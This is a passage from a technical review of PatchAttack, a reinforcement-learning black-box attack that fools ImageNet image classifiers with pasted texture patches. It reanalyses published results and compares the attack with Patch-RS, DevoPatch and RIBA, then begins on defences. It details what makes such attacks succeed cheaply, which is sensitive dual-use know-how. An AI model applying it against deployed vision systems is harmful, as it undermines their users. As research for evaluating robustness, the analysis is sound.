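However, the agent isn't designed to exploit the similarity between neighbouring positions. If the output layer treats each column as a separate option, a success in column 50 makes the agent little more likely to choose column 51, just as the untried columns in the worked example gained nothing from the third column's success. HPA's random walk does use this similarity, because it makes small moves around the current arrangement. This may be one of the few ways in which the older search is better designed.

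The third action is an index into the textures of the target class, but an untargeted attack has no target class. If the agent had to search the textures of all 1,000 classes, the number of combinations would rise a thousandfold. More combinations would also work, because any wrong answer counts as a success.

### Adding patches one at a time

One patch is often not enough, especially in a targeted attack, so TPA adds more, up to a limit, and trains a new agent for each. TPA_N8_2%, for example, allows up to 8 patches of 2% each. TPA stops training new agents once the victim gives the wrong answer, so an easy photograph may need only one patch.

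This scheme is greedy, meaning that each step takes the best improvement it can find without regard to later steps. This keeps the search manageable, because choosing four patches of 4% together would mean searching about $10^{42}$ combinations, while four separate searches have about 126 billion in total. The agent in MPA chooses all its rectangles together, in one long series, so a single reward has to guide 12 or more actions.

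A greedy scheme can miss patches that work only in combination. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfinches side by side, and two patches, one over each bird's head, would be enough to change the prediction. Covering only one head barely lowers the score, because the other bird is still in full view. A single patch between the birds that hides part of each might lower it more, so the first agent puts its patch there. The second agent can then cover only one head, and the attack needs a third patch.

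Later agents can't move an earlier patch. The reward doesn't stop them from pasting over one to undo a mistake, but doing so uses up a patch. Each new agent also has to relearn which textures the victim model responds to, even if the previous agent had already narrowed them down. Starting over does help, though, if the previous agent had settled on a mediocre choice.

The attack needs a rule for when to stop working on one patch and start the next. Yang and colleagues stop training an agent when the difference in $\ln r$, averaged over three consecutive iterations, is less than 0.0001, where they define $r$ as the reward. The rule can't be applied as written, because the reward is negative and has no real logarithm. They probably mean $r$ to be the score inside the logarithm, which would make $\ln r$ the reward itself. A change of 0.0001 would then correspond, for example, to the target's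 score moving from 50% to 50.005%. Rewards usually vary by much more than that while the agent is still trying very different placements, so the rule probably takes effect only when the agent draws nearly the same placement every time.

An agent can reach this point without having found a placement that works. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a paper on attacks that change only a few pixels or a small region, tested TPA with a single 40-by-40-pixel patch and a random target class. On a VGG network, about 5% of the attacks succeeded, yet the median attack used only 34,000 of the 50,000 queries allowed, which *Sparse-RS* attributes to TPA's early stopping. So in a typical failure the agent stopped improving with queries left, and the limit of one patch ruled out a second agent. The agent may have settled too early, or perhaps no single patch of this size would have worked on those photographs.

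### A new agent for every photograph

PatchAttack trains from scratch on each photograph, whereas many reinforcement learning agents train on a large number of examples and then handle new ones with little or no further learning. An attack on 1,000 photographs therefore trains at least 1,000 agents, and the attack uses its queries to train them.

*Sparse-RS* accordingly classes PatchAttack with the image-specific attacks, which optimise a patch's content and location separately for each image. The agent can adapt fully to one image, and the attacker needs no collection of practice images. But nothing learned on one image helps with the next. If one lionfish texture worked particularly well on a certain victim, every new agent would have to rediscover it. An agent that took the image as input and trained on many of them might avoid this repetition, but it would need many queries before its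 first real attack.

Training on a single picture also makes the problem simpler than most in reinforcement learning. Each round starts from the same photograph and ends with one reward, and nothing the agent does in one round changes the next. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because the agent is like a player who has a fixed set of levers and must find out which ones pay. Each lever stands for one of the agent's options, and a single TPA patch has about 31.5 billion of them. Chung and colleagues studied the learning rule on bandit problems with two or three levers.

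An ordinary bandit player wants a high average reward, and REINFORCE also works to raise the average, but an attack needs only one success. Learning therefore helps only if it makes that success come sooner. If one in 200 random placements fools the victim, random guessing takes 200 queries on average, and an agent may have learned very little by then. If only one in a million does, 50,000 random guesses have about a 5% chance of finding one, and the attack depends on whether the rewards guide the agent toward placements that work.

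## How do patch area, number of patches and queries trade off?

On ImageNet, TPA succeeded on nearly every image, usually with far fewer queries than allowed. Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set on four networks: ResNet50, DenseNet121, ResNeXt50 and MobileNetV2. They allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. HPA and MPA placed three rectangles of any size and shape, while TPA placed squares of a fixed size until it succeeded or reached its limits. In targeted attacks, larger squares needed fewer queries but covered more area. In untargeted attacks, smaller squares needed fewer queries and covered less area.

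### Untargeted attacks

The main figures below are for ResNet50, with the range over the other three networks in brackets.

| Attack | Images still classified correctly | Average patch area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% (68.8–76.2%) | – | – |
| HPA | 0.4% (0.1–0.8%) | 18.05% (16.61–19.82%) | 10,000 (10,000) |
| MPA, gray | 0.0% (0.0%) | 6.57% (5.35–7.88%) | 9,659 (9,578–9,748) |
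| MPA, colour | 0.0% (0.0%) | 5.41% (4.11–6.23%) | 9,681 (9,603–9,752) |
| TPA_N4_4% | 0.3% (0.3–0.7%) | 5.06% (4.63–5.21%) | 1,137 (862–1,280) |
| TPA_N8_2% | 0.3% (0.3–0.5%) | 3.10% (2.74–3.25%) | 983 (756–1,088) |

All the attacks nearly always worked, so they differ mainly in area and queries. When both used three gray rectangles, MPA covered about a third as much of the picture as HPA. Letting the agent choose the colour reduced the area further, from 6.67% to 5.37% on average over the four networks. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that more complex patches help, so they tried textures.

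TPA_N8_2% used about a tenth as many queries as MPA, but the comparison is skewed in TPA's favour because the attacks stop at different points. TPA stops at the first wrong answer, while HPA takes all 10,000 samples and keeps the best one, and MPA's area penalty favours continuing after a success. A fair comparison would count the queries that HPA and MPA needed for their first wrong answer, which Yang and colleagues don't report. That number could be far lower than 10,000, and HPA stopped well short of that limit when given TPA's textures.

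The different stopping points put TPA at a disadvantage on area, since it does not shrink a covering that already works. TPA_N8_2% still covered the least on every network, but TPA_N4_4% did not always beat MPA. On MobileNetV2 it covered 4.63% of the picture, while MPA in colour covered 4.11%. MPA also left no image correctly classified on any of the four networks, which neither version of TPA achieved. Yang and colleagues' claim that TPA is the best attack in every respect is therefore slightly too strong for untargeted attacks.

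### Targeted attacks

| Attack | Images classified as the target | Average patch area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% (0.0–0.1%) | – | – |
| HPA | 23.2% (21.5–25.4%) | 71.54% (69.45–72.57%) | 50,000 (50,000) |
| MPA, colour | 25.9% (24.9–27.7%) | 18.45% (13.86–19.38%) | 28,361 (24,738–28,294) |
| TPA_N10_2% | 97.6% (97.1–98.5%) | 7.80% (7.59–7.87%) | 15,728 (15,189–15,920) |
| TPA_N10_4% | 99.7% (99.7–99.9%) | 9.97% (9.60–10.39%) | 8,643 (8,223–8,953) |
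| TPA_N10_10% | 100% (100%) | 15.36% (15.04–16.85%) | 3,747 (3,538–4,422) |

HPA's success rate of 23% is surprisingly high for gray rectangles, but the attack hid more than two thirds of the picture. The network can classify only what is still visible, and a search through 50,000 such remnants probably sometimes finds one that looks a little like the target class. Yang and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack. MPA had about the same success rate with a quarter of the area.

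MPA averaged 28,361 queries and failed on 74.1% of the images. If every failure had used all 50,000 queries, the average would have been at least 37,050. So either many agents stopped early because their rewards had stopped changing, or the average includes only successful attacks. The first explanation is more likely because Yang and colleagues did use early stopping. In that case, much of the average comes from failed attacks that stopped early.

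Failed attacks have little effect on TPA's averages because there are so few of them. TPA_N10_2% failed on 24 images. If each of those failures used ten patches and 50,000 queries, the successful attacks would have averaged 7.5% of the image and about 14,900 queries, close to the published 7.80% and 15,728.

### How many patches did the attacks use?

Yang and colleagues report the average area but not the average number of patches. Since each variant of TPA uses patches of one size, dividing the area by that size gives an estimate. Dividing the queries by the number of patches then gives the average cost of a patch. For ResNet50:

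| Variant | Goal | Patches per image | Queries per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPA_N4_4% | untargeted | 1.3 | 900 |
| TPA_N8_2% | untargeted | 1.6 | 630 |
| TPA_N10_2% | targeted | 3.9 | 4,030 |
| TPA_N10_4% | targeted | 2.5 | 3,470 |
| TPA_N10_10% | targeted | 1.5 | 2,440 |

(This arithmetic ignores overlap. If some patches overlapped and the published area counts each covered pixel once, the attacks used more patches than the table shows, and fewer queries for each.)

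An average of 1.3 patches means that most images needed only one. If a share $p$ of the images needed one patch and the others needed at least two, the average is at least $p + 2(1-p)$, or $2-p$. For TPA_N4_4%, $p$ must therefore be at least 73%. By the same reasoning, a single 10% patch was enough for at least 46% of the targeted attacks with TPA_N10_10%.

The last agent in a successful attack stops as soon as the victim gives the wanted answer, while the earlier ones continue until their rewards stop changing. The table's figures for queries per patch average over both, so an agent that fails probably uses more queries than they suggest. It might use many more, since the median attack in the single-patch test in *Sparse-RS* took 34,000 queries. That test used a different network and a patch area of about 3%, but the gap is too wide to treat the table's figures as a general estimate of queries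 per patch.

### Why larger patches need fewer queries

Increasing patch area from 2% to 10% cut the average number of queries for a targeted attack by a factor of 4.2, from 15,728 to 3,747. This was because the attack used 2.5 times fewer patches and 1.65 times fewer queries per patch.

The number of patches affects the number of queries because each new agent learns from scratch, so an attack with four patches goes through the slow early phase of learning four times.

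Each agent also has an easier task with larger patches. A 10% patch is about 71 pixels wide and a 2% patch about 32, so the larger patch can show more of a motif and hide more of the original object. A larger share of placements therefore probably works, and the agent finds one sooner. A larger square also fits into the picture in fewer positions, which reduces the number of combinations from about 42 billion for a 2% patch to 31.5 billion for a 4% patch and about 17 billion for a 10% patch. This reduction probably matters much less than the share of placements that work, because the agent tries only a few thousand combinations.

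The untargeted results don't follow this pattern. TPA_N8_2% used more patches than TPA_N4_4% but needed 12% to 16% fewer queries on all four networks. In an untargeted attack, a small patch in the right place may be enough, which would explain why 2% patches are not much worse, but not why they are better. Yang and colleagues note that the variant with smaller patches works better but don't explain why.

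### Why smaller patches save area

An attack must cover at least the area of one patch. If covering 3% of a photograph is enough to fool the victim model, an attack whose patches each cover 10% of the photograph still covers 10%, while one with 2% patches can stop after two, at 4%.

The published averages suggest that this accounts for most of the saving. On ResNet50, the average area minus the first patch is 5.8% of the picture for TPA_N10_2%, 6.0% for TPA_N10_4% and 5.4% for TPA_N10_10%. On the other three networks, it is between 5.0% and 6.9%. In the untargeted attacks, it is 1.1% for both patch sizes on ResNet50 and between 0.6% and 1.3% on the other networks. So the area covered after the first patch was roughly the same for every patch size, and the variants differed mainly in the size of the first patch.

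Larger patches also seem to achieve less for their size. After a first patch of 10%, the attack should need less additional area than after a first patch of 2%, but in both cases it added about as much area as the first patch had covered. This is probably because several small patches can go to separate sensitive places, each with its own texture, while one large square also covers pixels that contribute little.

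If the pattern continued, 1% patches would reduce the average area on ResNet50 to about 7%, less than one percentage point below the result with 2% patches. The attack would need about seven agents per image. It might do worse than this extrapolation, since a 1% patch is only 22 pixels wide and can show very little of a texture.

Each further reduction in patch area takes more queries per percentage point than the one before. Going from 10% patches to 4% patches reduces the area by 5.4 points and takes about 4,900 more queries, or roughly 900 per point. Going from 4% to 2% reduces it by another 2.2 points and takes about 7,100 more queries, or roughly 3,300 per point, and the success rate drops by 2.1 points. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price that Ilyas and colleagues cited for a commercial service, one targeted attack would cost about $9 with 10% patches, $21 with 4% patches and $38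 with 2% patches.

### Which images do the averages include?

Before any attack, ResNet50 classified only 728 of the 1,000 images correctly. For an untargeted attack, the other 272 count as successes from the start. Including them in the averages would make TPA seem to need less patch area and fewer queries than it does. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they treated these images, but their results rule out one possibility.

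If they had skipped the 272 images and counted each as zero queries, HPA's average could be no higher than 7,280, even if it used its full allowance on all the others. The published averages are 10,000 for HPA and 9,659 for gray MPA, so they can't have done this for those two attacks, and it would be odd to treat TPA differently.

They may instead have left the misclassified images out of the averages, in which case the figures for TPA stand as published. Or they may have run every attack on all 1,000 images. HPA would still use 10,000 queries on each of them, so its average can't tell us which. TPA, on the other hand, would paste one patch on a misclassified image, find that the answer was still wrong, and stop. The 272 images would then add one patch each and almost no queries, and the real attacks would have cost more than the averages show:

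| Variant | Published area | Area if all 1,000 images count | Published queries | Queries if all 1,000 images count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA_N4_4% | 5.06% | 5.5% | 1,137 | 1,560 |
| TPA_N8_2% | 3.10% | 3.5% | 983 | 1,350 |

(The adjusted columns are estimates for the 728 images that ResNet50 classified correctly, on the assumption that each of the other 272 took one patch and a negligible number of queries.)

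There is weak evidence that the averages include all the images, even those the network misclassified before the attack. TPA's untargeted averages for both area and queries rise with the network's accuracy, from MobileNetV2 through ResNet50 and DenseNet121 to ResNeXt50, with both patch sizes. Images misclassified from the start would produce this order, but so would less accurate networks being easier to fool in general. The order disappears in the targeted attacks, where an initial misclassification is of little use, and ResNeXt50 needed the fewest queries. Four networks are too few to settle the matter. Whether or not the averages include all the images, TPA_N8_2% used well under a fifth of its allowance on average.

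This question affects the success rates much less. Mahmood and Rathbun subtract the 0.3% of images that ResNet50 still classified correctly from 100% to get a success rate of 99.7%. But they define the success rate as a share of the images that the classifier got right before the attack. By that definition, TPA fooled ResNet50 on 725 of 728 images, or 99.6%. The lowest rate for either version of TPA is 99.1%, for TPA_N4_4% on ResNeXt50, so the claim of more than 99% success holds for all four networks.

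### Area allowed and area used

The name of each TPA variant gives the maximum area it can cover, which is much larger than the area it covered on average. TPA_N4_4% and TPA_N8_2% can both cover up to 16% of the picture, but on ResNet50 they covered averages of 5.06% and 3.10%. The maximums for the targeted variants are 20% with 2% patches, 40% with 4% patches, and nominally the whole picture with 10% patches.

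Yang and colleagues see the area limit as an advantage over HPA and MPA, which have none. TPA_N10_10% lacks this advantage in practice, because its ten patches of 10% add up to a limit of 100%. The different limits also make it harder to interpret the rise in success from 97.6% to 99.7% and 100%. Larger patches may be more effective, or the attacks may have succeeded more often because they could cover more of the picture. Five patches of 4% or two patches of 10% would have had the same 20% limit as TPA_N10_2%, but the paper doesn't test either. The two untargeted variants are easier to compare because they share a limit of 16%.

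Mahmood and Rathbun warn against this kind of comparison because a success rate means little without the constraints on the attack. One of their examples is the Square attack, which makes faint changes across the whole image. In one test it fooled ResNet50 on every image with an average of 73 queries, compared with 983 for TPA_N8_2%. The two attacks work under different limits, so these numbers don't show which is stronger. Their survey also lists PatchAttack as having no limit on queries or the size of the change, which is hard to defend because Yang and colleagues set a maximum for queries and, in TPA, for the number and size of the patches.

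The distinction between maximum and average area also reveals a few slips in the paper. The text compares TPA_N4_4% with "TPA_N8_8%", but the table lists TPA_N8_2%. The table must be right, because a single 8% patch would cover more than the average of about 3%. The "TPA_N8_10%" in the results for defended networks is probably TPA_N8_2% too, since it also covered about 3%. The introduction gives the average area for targeted attacks as below 10%. That is true of TPA_N10_2% on all four networks, but its success rate is about 98%. TPA_N10_4% has a success rate above 99%, but it covered slightly more than 10% on two of the four networks.

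A defender also can't work out from an average area how many images an attacker could change by covering, for example, 5% of the picture. With 4% patches, an average of 2.5 patches could mean that nearly every image needed two or three, or that most needed one and a minority needed six or more. A curve of success rate against area covered would distinguish these cases. The attack already produces the data for this curve because it adds one patch at a time, but Yang and colleagues publish only the averages.

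## Does the success come from reinforcement learning or from the textures?

In targeted attacks, the textures account for nearly all of PatchAttack's success, and reinforcement learning mainly reduces the number of queries. The most direct evidence is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues let HPA's random walk search the same colours and textures as their agents. Later tests by other researchers also suggest that a patch's content matters more than the search method, although textures from a dictionary are a poor choice for a single very small patch.

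### The same textures with a random walk

Yang and colleagues ran this experiment on ResNet50 with the usual images and query limits. The plain-colour attacks placed three coloured rectangles. The textured attacks placed squares that each covered 4% of the image, using up to four in an untargeted attack and up to ten in a targeted one.

| Patches and search | Targeted: success | Area | Queries | Untargeted: still correct | Area | Queries |
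|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour, random walk | 24.8% | 69.63% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 16.88% | 10,000 |
| Plain colour, learning | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Texture, random walk | 99.8% | 10.89% | 14,345 | 1.1% | 5.42% | 3,522.5 |
| Texture, learning | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 | 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 |

Changing from plain colour to textures raises targeted success by about 75 percentage points with either search method. Changing from the random walk to reinforcement learning raises it by one point with plain colour and lowers it by one image in a thousand with textures, which is a negligible difference. Yang and colleagues also take the strong result of the textured random walk as a sign of how important the texture dictionary is.

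When both use textures, reinforcement learning needs 40% fewer queries than a random walk for a targeted attack and 68% fewer for an untargeted one. The comparison is fair because the textured random walk must have stopped once it succeeded, unlike HPA in the main results.

With plain colour, learning also shrinks the covered area in targeted attacks, from 70% of the picture to 18%. Here the search must find the size of each rectangle as well as its place and colour, and the random walk is evidently bad at this. With textures, the size of each square is fixed, so the area depends only on how many squares the attack needs, which was about 2.7 with the random walk and 2.5 with learning.

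The comparison between colour and texture doesn't quite isolate the effect of texture, because the textured attacks can also use more patches and place them one at a time. Those differences might account for some of the 75 points, since Gupta and colleagues reached target classes using many thin bars of plain colour alone. A run with up to ten plain squares of 4% each would settle this, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

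A DevoPatch test by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem because it changed only the content of the patch. When they replaced the source photograph with a plain white, blue, green, yellow or pink image, untargeted attacks still worked on at least 99.9% of the images, but the rectangle had to cover 13.5% to 15.3% of the picture instead of 10.0%. Targeted attacks always succeeded with photographs but nearly always failed with plain images. (The targeted success rates for plain images are listed as 0.07 to 0.12 in a column where the other rates are percentages. The true rates may be 7% to 12%, since 0.07% of 1,000 images is less than one image.) DevoPatch needs a starting rectangle that already produces the target class, and a plain rectangle rarely does, whatever its size.

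### How much does the agent learn before it succeeds?

The worked example earlier in this account used three trials per update, but the real number is much larger. For untargeted attacks, *Sparse-RS* gives 25 rounds with a batch of 400 placements in each, settings that Yang and colleagues provided by personal communication. For targeted attacks, it doubled the batch size in the original code and used 50 rounds of 1,000 placements.

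If Yang and colleagues used similar settings in their tests, the agent learned very little in most untargeted attacks. TPA_N4_4% used about 900 queries per patch, or two to three batches. The agent draws its first 400 placements before it has learned anything, so it would typically have been updated only once or twice by the time it succeeded. Targeted attacks give the agent more opportunity to learn, since 3,470 queries per patch would be about seven batches of 500.

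It is therefore odd that learning saves a larger share of the queries in untargeted attacks. One update based on 400 placements may be quite informative, because the agent has tried each of the 180 columns about twice on average. But part of the saving may not come from learning. An untrained agent draws each new placement from the whole picture, while the random walk only shifts its current placement slightly. If the shifts are as small as Fawzi and Frossard's, the walk can use hundreds of queries in a region where no patch would work.

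Drawing textures and positions completely at random, with no walk and no agent, would help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the textures, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test. The reductions of 40% and 68% therefore measure their agent's advantage over one particular random walk, and the contribution of learning itself could be smaller.

### Building the patch from scratch

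Patch-RS, the patch attack in *Sparse-RS*, searches a patch's thousands of colour values directly, with neither a dictionary nor a learning agent.

Patch-RS starts with a patch in a random place, filled with 1,000 overlapping squares of random size. Each square has one of the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue fully on or off. In each round, the attack tries one change, submits the picture, and keeps the change only if it brings the attack closer to success. Most of the changes it tries recolour a random square within the patch, and the others move the patch. The recoloured squares shrink from about 13 pixels wide to single pixels, and near the end the attack changes only one colour channel of one pixel at a time. The moves also shrink, from up to three quarters of the picture's width at the start to zero by the end.

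For untargeted attacks, Patch-RS measures progress with the margin

$$L = f_y - \max_{k \neq y} f_k$$

where $f_y$ is the victim's score for the true class and $f_k$ its score for class $k$. The margin is negative exactly when the victim gives a wrong answer, which makes it a more reliable guide than TPA's untargeted reward.

*Sparse-RS* compared the two attacks on 500 ImageNet images, with one patch per image and the same query limits that Yang and colleagues used. The patches were 20 by 20 pixels for untargeted attacks and 40 by 40 for targeted ones.

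| Goal and network | TPA success | Patch-RS success | TPA average queries | Patch-RS average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, VGG | 46.1% | 87.8% | 6,085 | 2,160 |
| Untargeted, ResNet | 49.0% | 79.5% | 5,722 | 2,808 |
| Targeted, VGG | 5.1% | 72.7% | 29,934 | 22,912 |
| Targeted, ResNet | 6.0% | 55.6% | 31,690 | 30,290 |

Patch-RS won every comparison, the targeted ones by a very large margin. The result on VGG is especially bad for TPA, whose textures come from a VGG network and so might be expected to work best there.

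The details of the random search don't seem to matter much. When the same framework used SignHunter, an existing method for choosing pixel changes, it still succeeded on 82.6% of untargeted attacks on VGG. Starting with vertical stripes instead of squares, and leaving out the changes to single channels, gave a success rate of 85.6%. These versions can all set the pixels freely.

The balance between moving the patch and recolouring it matters more. Patch-RS succeeded on 76.8% of untargeted attacks on VGG when it made nine moves for every recolouring, and on 87.8% when it made four recolourings for every move. So an attacker with a limited number of queries should use most of them to improve the patch's content. TPA has little control over content beyond choosing among its textures.

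### Was it a fair test for TPA?

The patches covered 0.8% of the picture in the untargeted attacks and 3.2% in the targeted ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, even the smallest squares covered 2%, and a targeted attack needed about four of them. A 20-pixel square can show only a small part of a texture whose motifs may be several times as wide, so the dictionary was at a disadvantage.

With only one patch allowed, TPA also can't add another when the first isn't enough. *Sparse-RS* acknowledges that Yang and colleagues mostly used several patches, but treats a single patch as the standard setting. That is reasonable for measuring how well a classifier withstands one small patch, and Patch-RS is clearly the better tool for that purpose. The study didn't test whether Patch-RS would also win if both attacks could spread several patches over 10% of the picture.

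TPA's early stopping explains little of the gap. If TPA had spent its unused queries on new attempts, each as likely to succeed as the first, the limit of 50,000 queries would have allowed about 1.7 attempts at 29,934 queries each. Targeted success on VGG would then have risen from 5.1% to about 8%. The same calculation for untargeted attacks on VGG gives about 64% instead of 46.1%. Both estimates are generous, because an attack that fails once on a photograph will probably fail on it again, but they are still well below Patch-RS's success rates.

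The settings could matter more for the targeted attacks, because the *Sparse-RS* team adapted those from the published code, while Yang and colleagues supplied the untargeted ones. TPA might do better with careful tuning, but it would have to improve about ninefold to match *Sparse-RS* on ResNet.

The average query counts include failed attacks, which makes TPA look more efficient than it is. When Patch-RS fails, it uses its whole query allowance, while TPA often stops early. The two attacks therefore have similar averages in the targeted test on ResNet, but dividing each average by the success rate gives about 528,000 queries per success for TPA and about 54,000 for Patch-RS.

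The experiment also shows that small patches capable of fooling these networks almost always exist. A white-box attack with one 40-by-40-pixel patch produced the target class on 99.4% of the images for VGG and 94.8% for ResNet. So TPA's failures weren't due to the size of the patch alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the right piece of texture or the dictionary contained no piece that would have worked in a patch of that size.

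The comparison also can't show that random search searches better than reinforcement learning, because the two attacks differ in what they can paste as well as in how they search. A fair test of the search methods would give both the same textures, as Yang and colleagues did with their random walk, or let a reinforcement learning agent choose pixels freely.

### Textures without scores

Patch-RS builds its patch from the victim's scores, so it has to get all its information about the target class during the attack. TPA's dictionary already contains some of this information. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker see only the top label, the ranking reversed.

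Since the older attacks need scores, Chen and colleagues made artificial ones by label smoothing. The predicted class gets a score of about 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over all the classes. With $K$ classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the usual formula gives class $k$ the score

$$s_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k = \text{predicted}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

On ImageNet, that is 0.9001 for the predicted class and 0.0001 for each of the others. For ResNet-152 and 1,000 images, the results were:

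| Attack | Untargeted success | Area | Queries | Targeted success | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 98.8% | 28.48% | 10,000 | 0% | – | 50,000 |
| MPA | 99.5% | 14.10% | 10,000 | 1.8% | 35.87% | 50,000 |
| Patch-RS | 55.4% | 10.05% | 4,754 | 0.1% | 24.12% | 49,950 |
| TPA | 84.8% | 10.05% | 2,768 | 82.0% | 24.12% | 12,614 |
| DevoPatch | 100% | 10.00% | 1,350 | 100% | 23.78% | 1,262 |

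TPA kept most of its success, while Patch-RS almost never produced the target class. The same happened with ViT-B and Mixer-B, where Patch-RS produced the target class on at most 0.5% of the images. Chen and colleagues attribute TPA's result to the prior information in its textures.

The artificial scores give TPA's agent nothing to learn from. In a targeted attack, every failed placement gets the reward $\ln 0.0001 = -9.21$, whether the target class was a close second or the least likely. If every placement in a batch fails, the average reward is also −9.21, so subtracting it as the baseline leaves zero for each placement, and REINFORCE doesn't change the policy. The reward changes only when a placement succeeds, and the attack stops at the first success.

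So TPA with labels alone is essentially random guessing with textures, which is close to the control experiment missing from Yang and colleagues' paper. (This assumes that the baseline is the average reward. With another baseline, the agent would move away from placements it had tried, but it still couldn't tell which of them had almost worked.) With a large patch, random guessing succeeds on 82% of the images. The areas in the table match single squares 71 and 110 pixels wide, so the targeted attacks each used one big piece of texture. If every failed attack used all 50,000 queries, the successful ones needed about 4,400 on average.

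With scores, TPA_N10_10% succeeded on every image with 15% of the picture covered and 3,747 queries. The comparison is rough because that test used ResNet50 rather than ResNet-152, but it suggests that scores let an attack cover less of the picture and succeed on images where guessing fails. Learning is only one reason. Scores also let the attack add several patches in turn, because they show whether the first patch helped even when the label stays the same.

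Patch-RS fails for a related reason. It accepts a change only if its measure of progress improves, and with labels alone this can't happen until the attack succeeds. Until then, it keeps returning to its starting patch of random coloured squares, which has nothing to do with the target class. The agent in MPA does get varying rewards, because its reward includes a penalty for covered area. But before the first success, it can only learn from them to make its rectangles smaller, which is of little use if they don't work yet.

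DevoPatch doesn't need scores, because each query tells it whether a smaller or shifted version of its working rectangle still works.

The comparison between DevoPatch and TPA is less fair than the one between TPA and Patch-RS. TPA's squares had a fixed size, set close to DevoPatch's average area, while DevoPatch could cover more on difficult images and less on easy ones. Their query counts also aren't directly comparable, because TPA's stops at the first success, while DevoPatch's continues until the rectangle reaches its smallest size. TPA and Patch-RS, however, used patches of equal size under the same limits, so their results are good evidence that the textures work better than random colours.

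### Would a better learner help?

REINFORCE is an old rule that uses queries inefficiently. TPA's agent makes one update from a batch of several hundred queries and then draws a new batch. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, a method that is more efficient because it reuses past queries. RIBA makes faint changes to the whole image instead of using patches, so it is only weak evidence of what a better learner might do for PatchAttack.

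RIBA is a simplified version of soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm. It has two parts besides the victim. The actor is the policy, which draws the changes to the image. The critic is a small network that learns to predict the reward of a change without submitting it. One round goes as follows:

1. The actor draws a change $\delta$. For each colour value in a 32-by-32 picture, it has a mean and a spread, and it draws from the corresponding bell curve.
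2. The program submits the altered picture and computes the reward $r$, which is the logarithm of the highest wrong score minus the logarithm of the true class's score. If the reward is positive, the attack has succeeded and stops.
3. The program stores the pair $(\delta, r)$ in a memory called a replay buffer.
4. The critic $Q$ trains 40 times on stored pairs, to reduce the squared error $(Q(\delta) - r)^2$.
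5. The actor trains 120 times to produce changes that the critic rates highly. These steps cost no queries.

In step 5, the actor maximises the average of

$$Q(\delta) - \alpha \ln \pi(\delta)$$

where $\pi$ is its policy and $\alpha$ a weight that the program adjusts during the attack. The second term favours policies that keep their options open, which counters the tendency to settle too early that Chung and colleagues found with REINFORCE.

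Krone and colleagues also removed the photograph from the inputs of both the actor and the critic, because it never changes during an attack. The photograph doesn't change during an attack in PatchAttack either.

The natural comparison for RIBA is Square Attack, a random search that Patch-RS's pixel changes are also based on. The averages and medians below cover only successful attacks.

| Victim | RIBA success | Average queries | Median queries | Square Attack success | Average queries | Median queries |
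|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 107 | 50 | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 100% | 311 | 79 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

RIBA clearly wins on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. But Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on that same network and used the suggested settings for Square Attack, so the comparison favors RIBA.

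The ImageNet results are mixed. On Inception-v3, RIBA's median query count is about twice Square Attack's. Krone and colleagues attribute this to Square Attack's starting pattern, which works very well on convolutional networks. They also point out that RIBA does better on difficult images, averaging 2,069 queries on the hardest 5%, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. On ViT-B/16, RIBA has the lower median but a 52% higher average, so some images must have taken it a very large number of queries. They don't break down the results for that network by difficulty, but the averages suggest that RIBA's advantage on hard images doesn't extend to it.

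Overall, a modern reinforcement learner that reuses its queries roughly ties with a good random search. This is a better result for reinforcement learning than TPA's against Patch-RS, and RIBA's other experiments indicate where PatchAttack may be wasting queries.

In the most relevant experiment, RIBA needed far fewer queries when it trained after every query. It needed 107 that way, about 190 (24 batches) when it submitted 8 changes at a time before training again, and about 830 (13 batches) when it submitted 64. TPA submits several hundred placements between updates. REINFORCE can't simply switch to small batches, because a handful of rewards gives a very noisy estimate of the right direction for an update. A critic reduces this problem by learning from all the queries made so far.

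The largest gain in RIBA's tests came from using logarithms of the scores in the reward, rather than the scores themselves, which PatchAttack already did. This reduced the average number of queries from 579 to 107. Increasing the actor's training from 20 steps per query to 120 only reduced the average from 120 queries to 107.

Adapting RIBA to textured patches would take some work, because its actor improves by following the slope of the critic's prediction, which requires actions that can change gradually. A patch's position meets this requirement, and a critic that took the coordinates as numbers could learn that neighbouring positions earn similar rewards, which TPA's agent has no built-in way of doing. The choice among 30 textures is harder to adapt, because texture 12 isn't halfway between textures 11 and 13 in any useful sense. One could describe each texture by a few numbers that summarise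 its Gram matrices, or let the agent choose the texture separately.

Even a perfect learner could only use textures from the dictionary. With several patches, TPA already succeeds on nearly every image, so better learning could reduce its 8,643 queries but would prevent few failures. Failures are common with one small patch, but better learning could prevent them only on images where some piece of texture works, and nobody has measured how many such images there are.

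## Which defences and which models withstand it?

None of the three defences that Yang and colleagues tested stopped TPA. Training on photographs with pieces of other photographs pasted in helped far more. A ResNet-50 trained this way still classified about half of the test images correctly under attack. Certified defences can guarantee, for many images, that no single patch of a given size will change the classification, but most targeted TPA attacks use several patches. Monitoring queries also looks promising, though the evidence comes from other attacks.

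### Feature Denoising

Feature Denoising hardens a network against faint changes spread over the whole image. It uses adversarial training, in which the network trains on images an attack has just altered and learns to give the right answer. It also adds steps that smooth the network's feature maps by non-local means, which replaces each value with an average over places where the features look alike. A faint attack tends to appear in the feature maps as scattered noise, and averaging should remove much of it. Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille helped develop this defence before co-writing PatchAttack.

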